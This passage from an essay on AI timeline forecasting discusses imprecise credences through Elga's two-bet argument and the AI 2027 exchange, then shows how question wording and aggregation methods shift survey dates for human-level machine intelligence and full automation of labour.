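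She might instead have an exact credence that she can't perceive accurately, just as people can't tell which of two nearly equal lines is longer. The dollar test alone can't rule this out, but an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg gives some reason to doubt that hidden exact credences are a general explanation. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if red is less likely than blue, so no exact probability for blue, even a hidden one, fits both. However, people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, and in some later experiments the pattern was rarer than psychologists had thought.

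Whether a forecaster has a hidden exact credence or none at all makes little difference to someone reading her published forecast. If she is equally comfortable with 45% and 50%, her choice between them carries almost no information. The difference matters more under careful questioning. An interviewer who offers her a series of lotteries with different odds may gradually find a hidden credence. But as long as she has to choose each time, the interviewer will end up with a number even if she has no exact credence, and no one could tell from the number that the procedure produced it.

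### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have exact credences. He imagines someone who cares only about money and knows in advance that she will be offered two bets on the same claim, one immediately after the other. Her opinion of the claim won't change between the offers. The claim can be anything, so suppose it is that AGI will arrive by 2040.

| | AGI by 2040 | No AGI by 2040 |
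|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Refusing both bets means giving up a guaranteed $5, so Elga thinks any rational person will accept at least one. If someone's exact credence in AGI by 2040 is *p*, the expected value of Bet A is 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive whenever *p* is below 60%. The expected value of Bet B is 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive whenever *p* is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with an exact credence will always accept at least one bet.

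But suppose her credence is the range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If each bet is optional, she may refuse Bet A and then Bet B.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The bettor could act as though her credence were the midpoint, 45%, but then she would value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, which a person who objects to exact credences should find just as arbitrary. (In a later correction, Elga credits Moss with showing that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had claimed, since a person who follows it can bet in ways that no exact credences would justify.) Refusing Bet A might instead narrow her range so that she then wants Bet B, but Elga replies that her evidence hasn't changed, and that choosing to wear a raincoat shouldn't make anyone more confident of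 rain. Or she could plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. But once she has refused Bet A, Bet B offers her exactly what it would offer someone who had never heard of Bet A, and she cares only about money, so Elga sees no more reason for her to obey a rule against breaking plans than to obey a superstition.

This last step is the weakest. When Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's argument on a forum in July 2026, a commenter called Evan objected that someone who knows Bet B is coming is choosing among four options from the start, and can rule out "neither" because "both" is better whatever happens. Grilo posted an AI model's reply that this doesn't explain what makes her accept Bet B once Bet A is gone. That is true, but she can accept it because she has already settled on a plan that avoids needlessly giving up money, and she has learned nothing new since. If she doubts that she will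 follow through, she can accept Bet A at the start, so that she can't end up with neither.

Philosophers have resisted Elga's argument in different ways. Before Elga wrote, Levi had accepted that a rational person may use different probabilities from the set in separate decisions, and Elga admits that he has no further argument against someone who finds refusing both bets reasonable. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value. Someone who applies that rule to the whole sequence at the outset takes both bets, because they guarantee $5 and every other option guarantees less. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need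 Not Be Sharp*, also thinks that Elga doesn't prove his case.

Even if Elga is right, his conclusion is little help to AI forecasters. It concerns perfectly rational agents, and he allows that theories of imprecise credence may still suit people who fall short of that. He also says that two rational people might have different exact credences on the same evidence. If his argument applied to a forecaster undecided between medians of 2033 and 2036, that forecaster should have a single distribution, but the argument wouldn't determine which one or show that the forecaster already had one before being asked.

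### The exchange about AI 2027

The same dispute came up in LessWrong comments about the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. After one of the forecasters defended publishing models that rely on intuitive estimates, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected. He argued that AGI is so unlike anything forecasters have predicted before, and gives them so little feedback, that their intuitions can't justify one exact distribution. He also cited the persistent disagreement about AGI among well-informed people.

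Another commenter took this as a general argument against having probabilities, or at least medians, for unprecedented events, and noted that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. DiGiovanni replied that beliefs about AGI should still be probabilistic, but that beliefs should be less precise the more unprecedented the event. He said forecasters' past successes show that people can be accurate up to some level of precision in some fields, but he didn't think anyone knew how far to extend that to AGI. The commenter answered that a set of probabilities isn't a probability, just as a range of numbers isn't a number, and that DiGiovanni was in effect refusing to state a median.

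When the *AI 2027* author asked him what he wanted forecasters to do instead, he described someone who is building a model, wonders whether the median for some quantity should be 40 or 50, and finds no good reason to prefer either. He would keep the whole range from 40 to 50. But he didn't think every comparison was like this. If he had to choose between 2030 and 2060 as his median for AGI, he would trust his sense that progress is too fast for 2060. He thought he could trust it only because he had followed the research.

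The author agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters very precisely, but thought the work was still worthwhile because it gave people new frameworks for thinking about timelines and showed the reasoning behind the forecast more openly than a qualitative account could. This is a good defence of publishing a model, but it doesn't show that the model should produce a single curve. DiGiovanni replied in roughly this way. He thought that if the authors' real beliefs were imprecise, an imprecise but still quantitative forecast would be more transparent, and an exact one might mislead.

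A forecaster with a range of 10% to 40% could report the midpoint, 25%, but DiGiovanni has explained elsewhere why he wouldn't. Some reasons favour a higher figure and some a lower one, and he can't say that either group is stronger or that they are exactly equal. Reporting 25% treats them as equal and hides the fact that he couldn't weigh them. He is right that 25% alone leaves this out, but a forecaster who publishes "25%, but I could defend anything from 10% to 40%" keeps nearly all of that information and gives readers a number to compare with other people's.

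### Wide distributions, imprecise ones and their end points

A forecast can be very uncertain without being imprecise. The distribution that Yudkowsky invented to answer Humbali, with a median 50,000 years away, was extremely wide but exact. The two curves in the first section's table are also exact, though each spreads its probability over many decades. They give a 40% and a 32% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. Somebody who gives each curve half their credence has a new exact curve, with a 36% chance by that date. Somebody who has no view on how to weight the two curves has an imprecise credence of 32–40%.

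Forecasters often publish ranges without making clear what the ranges represent. A range of dates might be the interval that contains 80% of the probability in one exact distribution, or a set of medians the forecaster can't choose between. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 could be a spread of exact credences among its members, or a single imprecise credence. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether any individual forecaster puts the chance at 65%.

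In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that whole percentages give a speaker a hundred options, while "likely" and "unlikely" give two, and that using them doesn't claim more precision than the speaker can support. Readers can learn to treat "43%" as "somewhere in the low forties", which answers complaints about spurious digits but doesn't help a forecaster who has no grounds for preferring 43% to 30%.

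A range also has a precision problem. A forecaster who can't choose between medians of 2033 and 2036 will probably also struggle to explain why 2039 is in the range and 2040 isn't. Elga mentions the suggestion that the boundaries should be vague too. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats imprecise credence as a case of vagueness, like the lack of a sharp line between tall and not tall, and thinks that this also defeats Elga's argument. Lyon (2017) combines the two ideas in one model and reports empirical results suggesting that the model can help people combine several forecasters' credences more accurately. These proposals describe the forecaster's state of mind better than a range with sharp limits, but anyone who publishes a range still has to give two numbers as its limits.

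Choosing very wide limits doesn't avoid the problem either. A range from 0% to 100% makes no claim, and a forecaster who starts with every possible distribution may remain just as undecided after seeing a great deal of evidence, which philosophers call the inductive learning problem. The forecaster therefore has to use judgement to choose limits that exclude something, and some of the false precision moves to the ends of the range. But a published range also shows readers roughly how much the central figure could have changed without the forecaster objecting, which they can't learn from a single distribution, however wide it is.

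## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

A forecaster who could defend any median between 2033 and 2039 may choose which one to report based on how an interviewer words the question. Survey researchers have tested this by asking randomly chosen groups about the same AI milestone in different ways, and the groups' answers have differed by decades.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

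An interviewer can ask about a cumulative distribution in two ways. In a fixed-year question, the interviewer names a year and asks for the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. In a fixed-probability question, the interviewer names a probability and asks for the year by which it is reached. The forecaster in the first section's table would answer "40%" if asked about 2030, and "2030" if asked about 40%. If *F*(*y*) is her probability of arrival by year *y*, fixed-year questions collect values of *F* and fixed-probability questions collect values of its inverse, so three answers of either kind give three points on the same curve.

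Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that an AI milestone will never be reached cannot honestly name a year by which it is 90% likely to be reached. They can still give the probability that it will be reached by a fixed year, and the problem shouldn't affect the year they give for 50%.

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has compared the two forms in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it has run four times since 2016 with researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, some respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone within 10, 25 and 50 years, while others gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*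 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the form of the question affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey, as it had in the pilot studies.

For HLMI, the fixed-probability questions produced earlier dates. In a regression on the logarithm of each person's median, that form had a coefficient of −0.34, which means timelines about 29% shorter. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.044), and the effect was much smaller than the regional one: respondents who had been undergraduates in North America gave timelines nearly three times as long as those who had been undergraduates in Asia. People from different regions may really disagree, but the form of the question should not have changed the answers.

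Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, where timelines were 57% shorter when questions gave fixed probabilities than when they gave fixed years. If the fixed-year group had put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 40 years away, the fixed-probability group would have put it about 17 years away.

In the raw answers to the 2023 ESPAI, the forecast for HLMI depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. When asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, the median respondent gave a date 20 years away, in 2043. When asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year, the median respondent gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, in 2063. No single cumulative distribution passes through both sets of points.

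Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a similar ratio after fitting a curve to each person's answers, with forecasts of 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities and 34 when it fixed the years. They weighted the two groups equally to get the published date of 2047. A survey that used only one form of the question would have published a date of about 2040 or about 2057.

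The 17-year gap between the forms of the question is also larger than the 13 years by which the published date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those surveys. The movement was still real, because even the form that gave later dates produced a forecast of 34 years in 2023, less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

### Why a date comes out earlier than a probability

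Nobody has established why fixed-probability questions produce earlier dates. People asked for the year with a 50% chance may instead give the year they consider most likely. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as most AI timelines do, the most likely year (the mode) comes before the year with a 50% chance (the median), so a forecaster who confused the two would give too early a date (five years too early in the first section's example). A fixed-year question leaves less room for this mistake because it doesn't ask the forecaster to pick a year. ESPAI could test this explanation by also asking for the most likely year.

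The years named in a fixed-year question may also suggest to respondents what range of dates is reasonable. The 2023 results don't fit well with the common habit of answering "50%" when one has no idea. That habit would have pulled the fixed-year answers at 20 years towards 50%, but the median answer there was 30%.

It isn't clear which form is better. Grace and colleagues say in the 2016 report that the forecasting literature had documented such differences but gave no clear guidance about accuracy, and the report on the 2023 survey is equally neutral. Averaging the two is reasonable if they are equally likely to be wrong in opposite directions. If one form is roughly right and the other badly biased, the average is less accurate than the good form alone.

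The 50% date for HLMI moved again in the fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It was 2042, five years earlier than in 2023, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Portfolio says the respondents estimated the year, although only half of them did so in earlier surveys. Readers can't tell from a single date whether the two forms of the question still produce different answers, since 2042 could come from two groups that gave the same year or from two groups more than a decade apart.

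### Every task and every occupation

The gap is even larger between forecasts for two milestones that sound almost the same. In each ESPAI, some respondents forecast the "full automation of labour" (FAOL) instead of HLMI. They estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the table, the FAOL date for the 2016 survey is the survey year plus the reported 122 years.

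| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) was more than sixty years in the first three surveys and slightly less in the fourth. The dates are also in the wrong order. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL must arrive no later than HLMI. The probability of FAOL by any given year should then be at least as high as the probability of HLMI. The 2023 respondents instead gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance only by 2037.

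Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know what explains it, but they mention several possibilities. The link between tasks and occupations is debatable, and some respondents may not have seen a job as a collection of tasks. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were supposed to consider only whether automation was feasible. And before answering about FAOL, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last.

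In the 2016 results, respondents from Asia put the automation of the AI researcher's job 109 years away and HLMI 30 years away. Those from North America gave about 124 years for the job and 74 for HLMI. Thoughts of robots and manual dexterity can't fully explain these gaps, because AI research involves little physical work. The difficulty of automating the last few occupations can't either, because this is just one job. Respondents may have found it easier to think of things a machine couldn't do when they pictured their own work than when they considered "every task" in the abstract.

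An expected delay in adoption could explain a long gap between machines being able to do people's jobs and machines replacing them, but only if many respondents ignored an explicit instruction. That is plausible. When the 2023 survey asked how much slower progress would have been with half as much of each input, such as computing power or funding, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected they had misunderstood the question. Expected disruption could also explain part of the gap, but only if respondents considered it both likely and severe enough to delay automation by decades.

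Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests less charitably that respondents chose not to think very hard about the question. He asks whether they really expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for several generations without replacing them, even while it does the AI research. Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent may have held that view. But researchers assigned the questions at random, and two large random groups would rarely differ by so much if a typical respondent had worked out what either milestone implied for the other.

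The gap also complicates the first section's comparison between AI Futures and LEAP, because LEAP defines AGI by occupations and AI Futures defines its white-collar milestone by tasks. If LEAP's experts react to "occupation" as ESPAI's respondents seem to, some of the apparent disagreement comes from that word. ESPAI's date for HLMI is 2042, earlier than LEAP's 2050 for AGI, even though HLMI is in most respects the harder milestone, since it includes physical tasks. But LEAP asked different people a more indirect question, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

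### Describing an event in parts

Psychologists have a theory that predicts some of these effects. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge the probability of a description of an event, and not of the event itself. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of supporting evidence. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one hypothesis and *s*(*B*) the support for its rival, then

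judged probability of *A* = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Listing the parts of a hypothesis usually makes it seem more likely, because the list reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked or given too little weight. In a study by Tversky and Koehler, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%.

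The formula shows how wording could change a timeline forecast in the same way, even if the respondent learns nothing new. Suppose "AGI by 2040" and "no AGI by 2040" each have a support of 3, which gives AGI a probability of 50%. If an interviewer describes AGI as arriving either through larger versions of today's models or through some new method, and the support for "AGI by 2040" rises to 4, its probability rises to 4/7, or 57%. If the interviewer instead lists ways AGI might fail to arrive, such as a war, a ban or a shortage of chips, and the support for "no AGI by 2040" rises to 4, the probability of AGI falls to 3/7, or 43%.

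People can be incoherent in this way even when their answers to simple pairs of questions look consistent. Support theory's formula guarantees that the probabilities of "AGI by 2040" and "no AGI by 2040" add up to 100%. The inconsistency appears only when someone splits one of those possibilities into narrower ones. The forecaster in the previous section's Dutch book, who gave two shorter periods more total probability than the whole period, fits this pattern. An interviewer could reveal the inconsistency just by asking about shorter periods.

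The theory may also explain why the FAOL questions produced such late dates. Full automation has not been reached if even one occupation cannot yet be automated, so "not yet" covers many possibilities, such as surgeons, AI researchers or nurses still being needed. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they had considered four jobs separately and thought of another that would be automated especially late. This would have increased the support for "not yet", while people who answered the HLMI question had not first gone through a list of jobs.

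This explanation is plausible but untested. In 2023 everyone who forecast FAOL had first answered the questions about individual jobs, so the survey can't separate the effect of those questions from the effect of the definition. AI Impacts could separate them by omitting the job questions for a random half of respondents. Even if the job questions matter, they can't fully explain the very late dates forecast for AI researchers, which concern a single job. Support theory also does little to explain the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, since neither form divides the event into parts.

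### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of wording is on estimates of the probability of human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed members of the public. Their estimates of extinction were about a million times lower when it asked for odds and gave reference examples than when it asked for percentages. A difference that large would turn 5% into one in twenty million.

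These people probably didn't have a definite probability of extinction in mind. But the question changed in two ways at once, by asking for odds instead of percentages and by adding reference examples. Very small numbers are easier to write as odds. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten million has to write 0.00001% as a percentage, and many people will type 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely". The examples could also have lowered the estimates, by showing people how rare some familiar misfortunes are or by suggesting that the right answer was in the same range. To tell these effects apart, researchers would also have to ask some people for percentages with examples and others for odds without them.

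Expert estimates of extinction risk have varied much less with the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods says that respondents in 2023 answered four variants of the question about outcomes like human extinction. The median was 5% for most variants and 10% for one. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the mean was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for three variants taken together.

AI Impacts describes the finding as robust across questions, and it did hold when the content of the questions changed. But every version asked for a percentage, so the results don't show what researchers would say if they had to give odds. A researcher who has thought about the risk and means 10% would presumably write "one in ten", while one who typed 5% to express a vague worry might write almost any odds. Many answers of either kind could be behind the medians of 5% and 10%.

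For most questions about timelines, the choice between percentages and odds should matter less. People can easily express a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2035 either way. The risk of error is greater at the early end of a distribution, where a forecaster might write "2%" for next year without having considered whether they mean one in fifty or one in five thousand. The difference would matter a great deal to someone who has to prepare for very early arrival.

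### Which kind of question gives repeatable results

Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared the forms of question in an experiment in which 1,147 participants made scorable forecasts in repeated surveys. They measured how well a person's accuracy in one survey predicted their accuracy in another. The correlation was .58 for quantile (fixed-probability) questions and .26 for questions that asked for a probability.

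Accuracy in one survey accounts for about 34% of the variation in accuracy in the other with quantile questions, but only about 7% with probability questions (these figures are the squared correlations). Under the usual formula for lengthening a test, a researcher would need roughly four times as many probability questions to rank people as reliably as quantile questions do, assuming the extra questions resembled the existing ones. This gives an organisation that wants to find good forecasters from a short survey a good reason to ask for quantiles.

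A high correlation between forecasters' accuracy in two surveys doesn't show that quantile answers are closer to the truth, because it depends only on whether the same people do relatively well each time. Suppose three forecasters miss the right date by 5, 10 and 20 years in one survey, and by the same amounts in the next. Their accuracy correlates perfectly, and it would still do so if every error doubled. A form of question that made everyone's dates far too early could therefore still produce a high correlation.

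Some of the difference may come from scoring rather than from how people think. A fixed-year question has a yes-or-no result, so someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance will get a poor score three times in ten. Over a small number of questions, this luck can hide a real difference in skill. A quantile answer gets credit for being near the right value, so each question gives the scorer more information about the forecaster. But psychologists have often found that people who give the 10% and 90% points of a distribution put them too close together, so the truth falls outside the range more than 20% of the time.

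The participants also weren't forecasting AGI, and researchers can't check directly whether quantile questions are more reliable for events decades away. If they are, ESPAI's shorter timelines come from the more reliable form of question. That would be a reason to trust those timelines for ranking researchers once the milestone has arrived, but not to prefer 2040 to 2057 today.

### What kind of belief the answers show

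A critic of published probabilities could take all this as proof that respondents have no belief about when AGI will arrive and invent a number when asked. A defender could reply that they do have a belief, but surveys measure it badly. Nearly all the comparisons involve different groups of people, so they don't directly show which view is right. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years might have given the same answer to a fixed-year question, or might have said 30% without noticing any conflict.

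There is some evidence that the forecasts reflect real beliefs. Different groups of specialists can give similar dates when the wording stays the same. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 results with a survey by Toby Walsh that had an almost identical HLMI question. The median year was 2057 among their machine-learning researchers, 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia, Europe and North America also all expected truck drivers to be automated before surgeons, and surgeons long before AI researchers. Respondents who were making numbers up would be unlikely to agree on the order.

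The two wordings agree more closely on how forecasts change over time than on the dates themselves, though not perfectly. Since 2022 the dates for HLMI and FAOL have both moved earlier in each survey, which suggests that respondents reacted to real progress whichever question they received. But between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Anyone tracking expert opinion over those years with a single wording could have reported either almost no change or a long delay, depending on the wording.

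Other results suggest that many respondents had no detailed distribution in mind before the survey. In 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought very little or only a little about when HLMI or something similar would be developed. The median answers for FAOL that year were 50, 100 and 200 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Each number is double the one before it, so these look like rough guesses at a scale.

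AI researchers probably have a real but coarse expectation, and much of the precision in their answers comes from the question. A person may firmly believe that HLMI is decades away, not months or centuries, without having any view on whether its median date is 20 or 40 years off. This fits the imprecise credences described in the previous section, since a question can push the answer towards one end of a range without contradicting anything the person believes. However, the survey results would look the same if researchers had exact beliefs that each question distorted in a different direction. The public's estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a million between versions of the question, which suggests that people have little belief about the size of the risk beyond a sense that it is small.

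Researchers could learn more by asking the same people both kinds of question, showing them any conflict between their answers, and letting them revise. They could then repeat the exercise some weeks later with the questions in a different order. If people returned to roughly the same curve each time, then either they already had a belief that the original survey measured badly, or they had at least formed a stable one since. If their answers still depended on which question came first, researchers could infer little about their beliefs from the exact numbers.

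Individual forecasters can try a simpler version before publishing. A forecaster whose median is 2035 can set that number aside, later ask herself for the probability of arrival by 2030, 2035 and 2040, and check whether she gives 50% for 2035, as her median implies. If she gives 35%, she can publish both answers with the exact wording of each question, so readers can see how much her forecast depends on the wording.

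## How survey answers become a published curve

Survey organisers have to turn thousands of partial answers into one curve, whereas an individual forecaster can publish her answers as she gave them. Each step involves a choice that respondents never see. AI Impacts' 2023 survey is the best-documented case. Its most quoted result is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers to find out how much that date and the curve around it depend on the analysis.

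### Fitting a curve to three answers

Each respondent gave three numbers about HLMI. Some were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The others gave probabilities for three fixed years. Grace and colleagues first had to clean the data. They recorded "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years. Some people had typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years. In the survey as a whole, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative distribution, so Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

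They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, shape and time scale, so matching two points determines the rest of the curve. This works well for the median answers. The gamma curve that passes through 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years reaches 90% after about 53 years, close to the 50 that respondents gave. But someone might answer 5, 10 and 100 years because she expects HLMI soon but thinks it could take very long if today's methods fail. A gamma curve through her first two points reaches 90% after only about 18 years, so no gamma curve passes through all three.

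When a curve has to miss, the analyst needs a rule for how much each miss counts, called a loss function. Let *pᵢ* be the probability at one of the respondent's three points and *qᵢ* the probability that the fitted curve gives there. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error:

*L* = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)²

Adamczewski argues that they should have used the log loss:

*L* = −Σ [*pᵢ* log *qᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *qᵢ*)]

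One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. This cut the chance that it would take longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. By squared error, this is no worse than turning 50% into 60%, since both are misses of about ten points. Log loss penalises the first miss about 26 times as heavily as the second, after subtracting the loss that even a perfect fit would have.

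In the worst fits Adamczewski looked at, the curve matched two of the three points and missed the other, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. He estimates informally that squared error fitted more than 15% of respondents extremely badly. Yet the combined curve hardly changed when he switched to log loss, or when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Most individual fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little. The fit therefore matters to anyone who wants to quote or score a single respondent, but it is not a good reason to distrust the 2047 date. The method behind his flexible curves is proprietary, although he has published the fitted results. Because they change the combined curve so little, a survey organiser might reasonably prefer a gamma curve with log loss, which anybody can reproduce.

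### Combining the curves

Combining the curves matters much more. For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of all the respondents' probabilities. They could also have taken the median, or the geometric mean of odds. For that last method, an analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* respondents together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability. Adamczewski compares the methods on two pairs of forecasts:

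| Method | 1% and 10% | 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% |

When the lower forecast drops from 1% in the first pair to 0.1% in the second, the mean (also the median, with only two forecasts) barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about two-thirds. That sensitivity helps if the person who said 0.1% meant one in a thousand, but hurts if they only meant "very unlikely".

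The geometric mean of odds doesn't work for this survey because, for nearly every year, some respondents' fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the combined probability zero whatever everybody else thinks. An analyst can prevent this by capping extreme answers, but then the result depends on the cap. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like the geometric mean of odds with every answer below 10% raised to 10% and every answer above 90% lowered to 90%. He thinks this ignores a lot of information, especially since half the respondents were asked for the years in which the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

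Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works even worse. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean answer was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For a 90% chance, the mean was about 457,000 years. Four people answering "never" would be enough to produce roughly that figure.

The median avoids these problems, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. But it can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. Suppose three experts out of ten give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and the other seven give it 1%. The median is 1% and the mean is 18.7%. A reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should assign a probability of 18.7%, and the median would be a poor guide for someone preparing for early arrival. Adamczewski uses the median, mainly for convenience, and has very little confidence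 that it is an improvement.

He also merged the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), giving each question equal weight. The table shows the combined effect of both changes.

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities (as published) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

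(The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's own calculation with the earlier method. Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% year.)

The 50% year moves from 2047 to 2073 mostly because he merges the two questions. For either question alone, his method gives nearly the same 50% year as theirs. Using the median instead of the mean has more effect on the ends of the curve. His merged curve reaches 80% in 2103, whereas averaging the two published curves would give an 80% year between 2110 and 2843. A minority who think full automation is centuries away can keep the mean below 80% for a very long time, but they don't hold down the median once most respondents are confident.

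Deciding whether to merge the questions is harder. Adamczewski considers them two wordings of one question, and expects readers to remember a single headline whatever the organisers do. Grace and colleagues gave both dates in their abstract, but of the seven articles Adamczewski found that cited either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, likewise lists 50% by 2047 as the survey's key finding on timelines and mentions full automation under the limitations of surveys. It also calls the figure a "median estimate", although 2047 is the year when the mean of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%.

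A merged date would make it harder for readers to pick the result they prefer. But 2073 depends on giving the two questions equal weight, and nobody has justified that weighting. If one wording confused people, the confusion also affects the merged date. Adamczewski rightly replies that Grace and colleagues can't object to merging on principle, because they already combine fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also differ by many years. Still, readers learn more from two dates and a plain statement of the gap than from one date in the middle that few respondents may have had in mind.

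### The disagreement behind one curve

A curve that rises slowly can mean that every expert is unsure, or that experts are sure of different things. If they all give AGI by 2040 a 30% chance, the mean is 30%. It is also 30% if half say 1% and the other half say 59%. In the second case at least half the experts must be badly wrong, and a reader would want to know why they disagree before relying on the average.

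The 2023 answers look much more like the second case. In Adamczewski's merged data, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. Opinion on FAOL was especially polarised, with one large group of respondents having probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another having probabilities near one. The published 50% year for FAOL therefore reflects disagreement about whether full automation would happen by about then, more than a shared belief that the chances were even.

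Some of this spread comes from the wording, because the merged data include answers to different questions. Wording can't explain all of it, because even among people who were all asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Respondents may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

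Readers could easily misinterpret the shaded band around the average curve in the published graph. It is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shows how much the average might have changed if a different sample of researchers had answered. The band became narrower in 2023 because the survey was larger, not because researchers had come to agree. Grace and colleagues explain this in the caption and also draw a random selection of individual curves. A band containing 95% of individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Adamczewski replaces the confidence interval with the range of the middle half of respondents. He is more confident about this change than about any of his others, and it requires no decision about how to combine the answers.

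His advice on summaries is less convincing. He asks writers to give at least two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, which is clearly better than giving a single year. But for the shortest version, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Many readers would think experts are nearly sure of that range, when those figures leave a 20% chance that it becomes feasible before 2048 and a 20% chance that it is still not feasible by 2103. This version also leaves out the disagreement among experts, even though he considers showing the range of responses one of his most important changes. AI Impacts concedes that answers this varied must be fairly inaccurate individually, and recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

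### LEAP's "rapid" scenario

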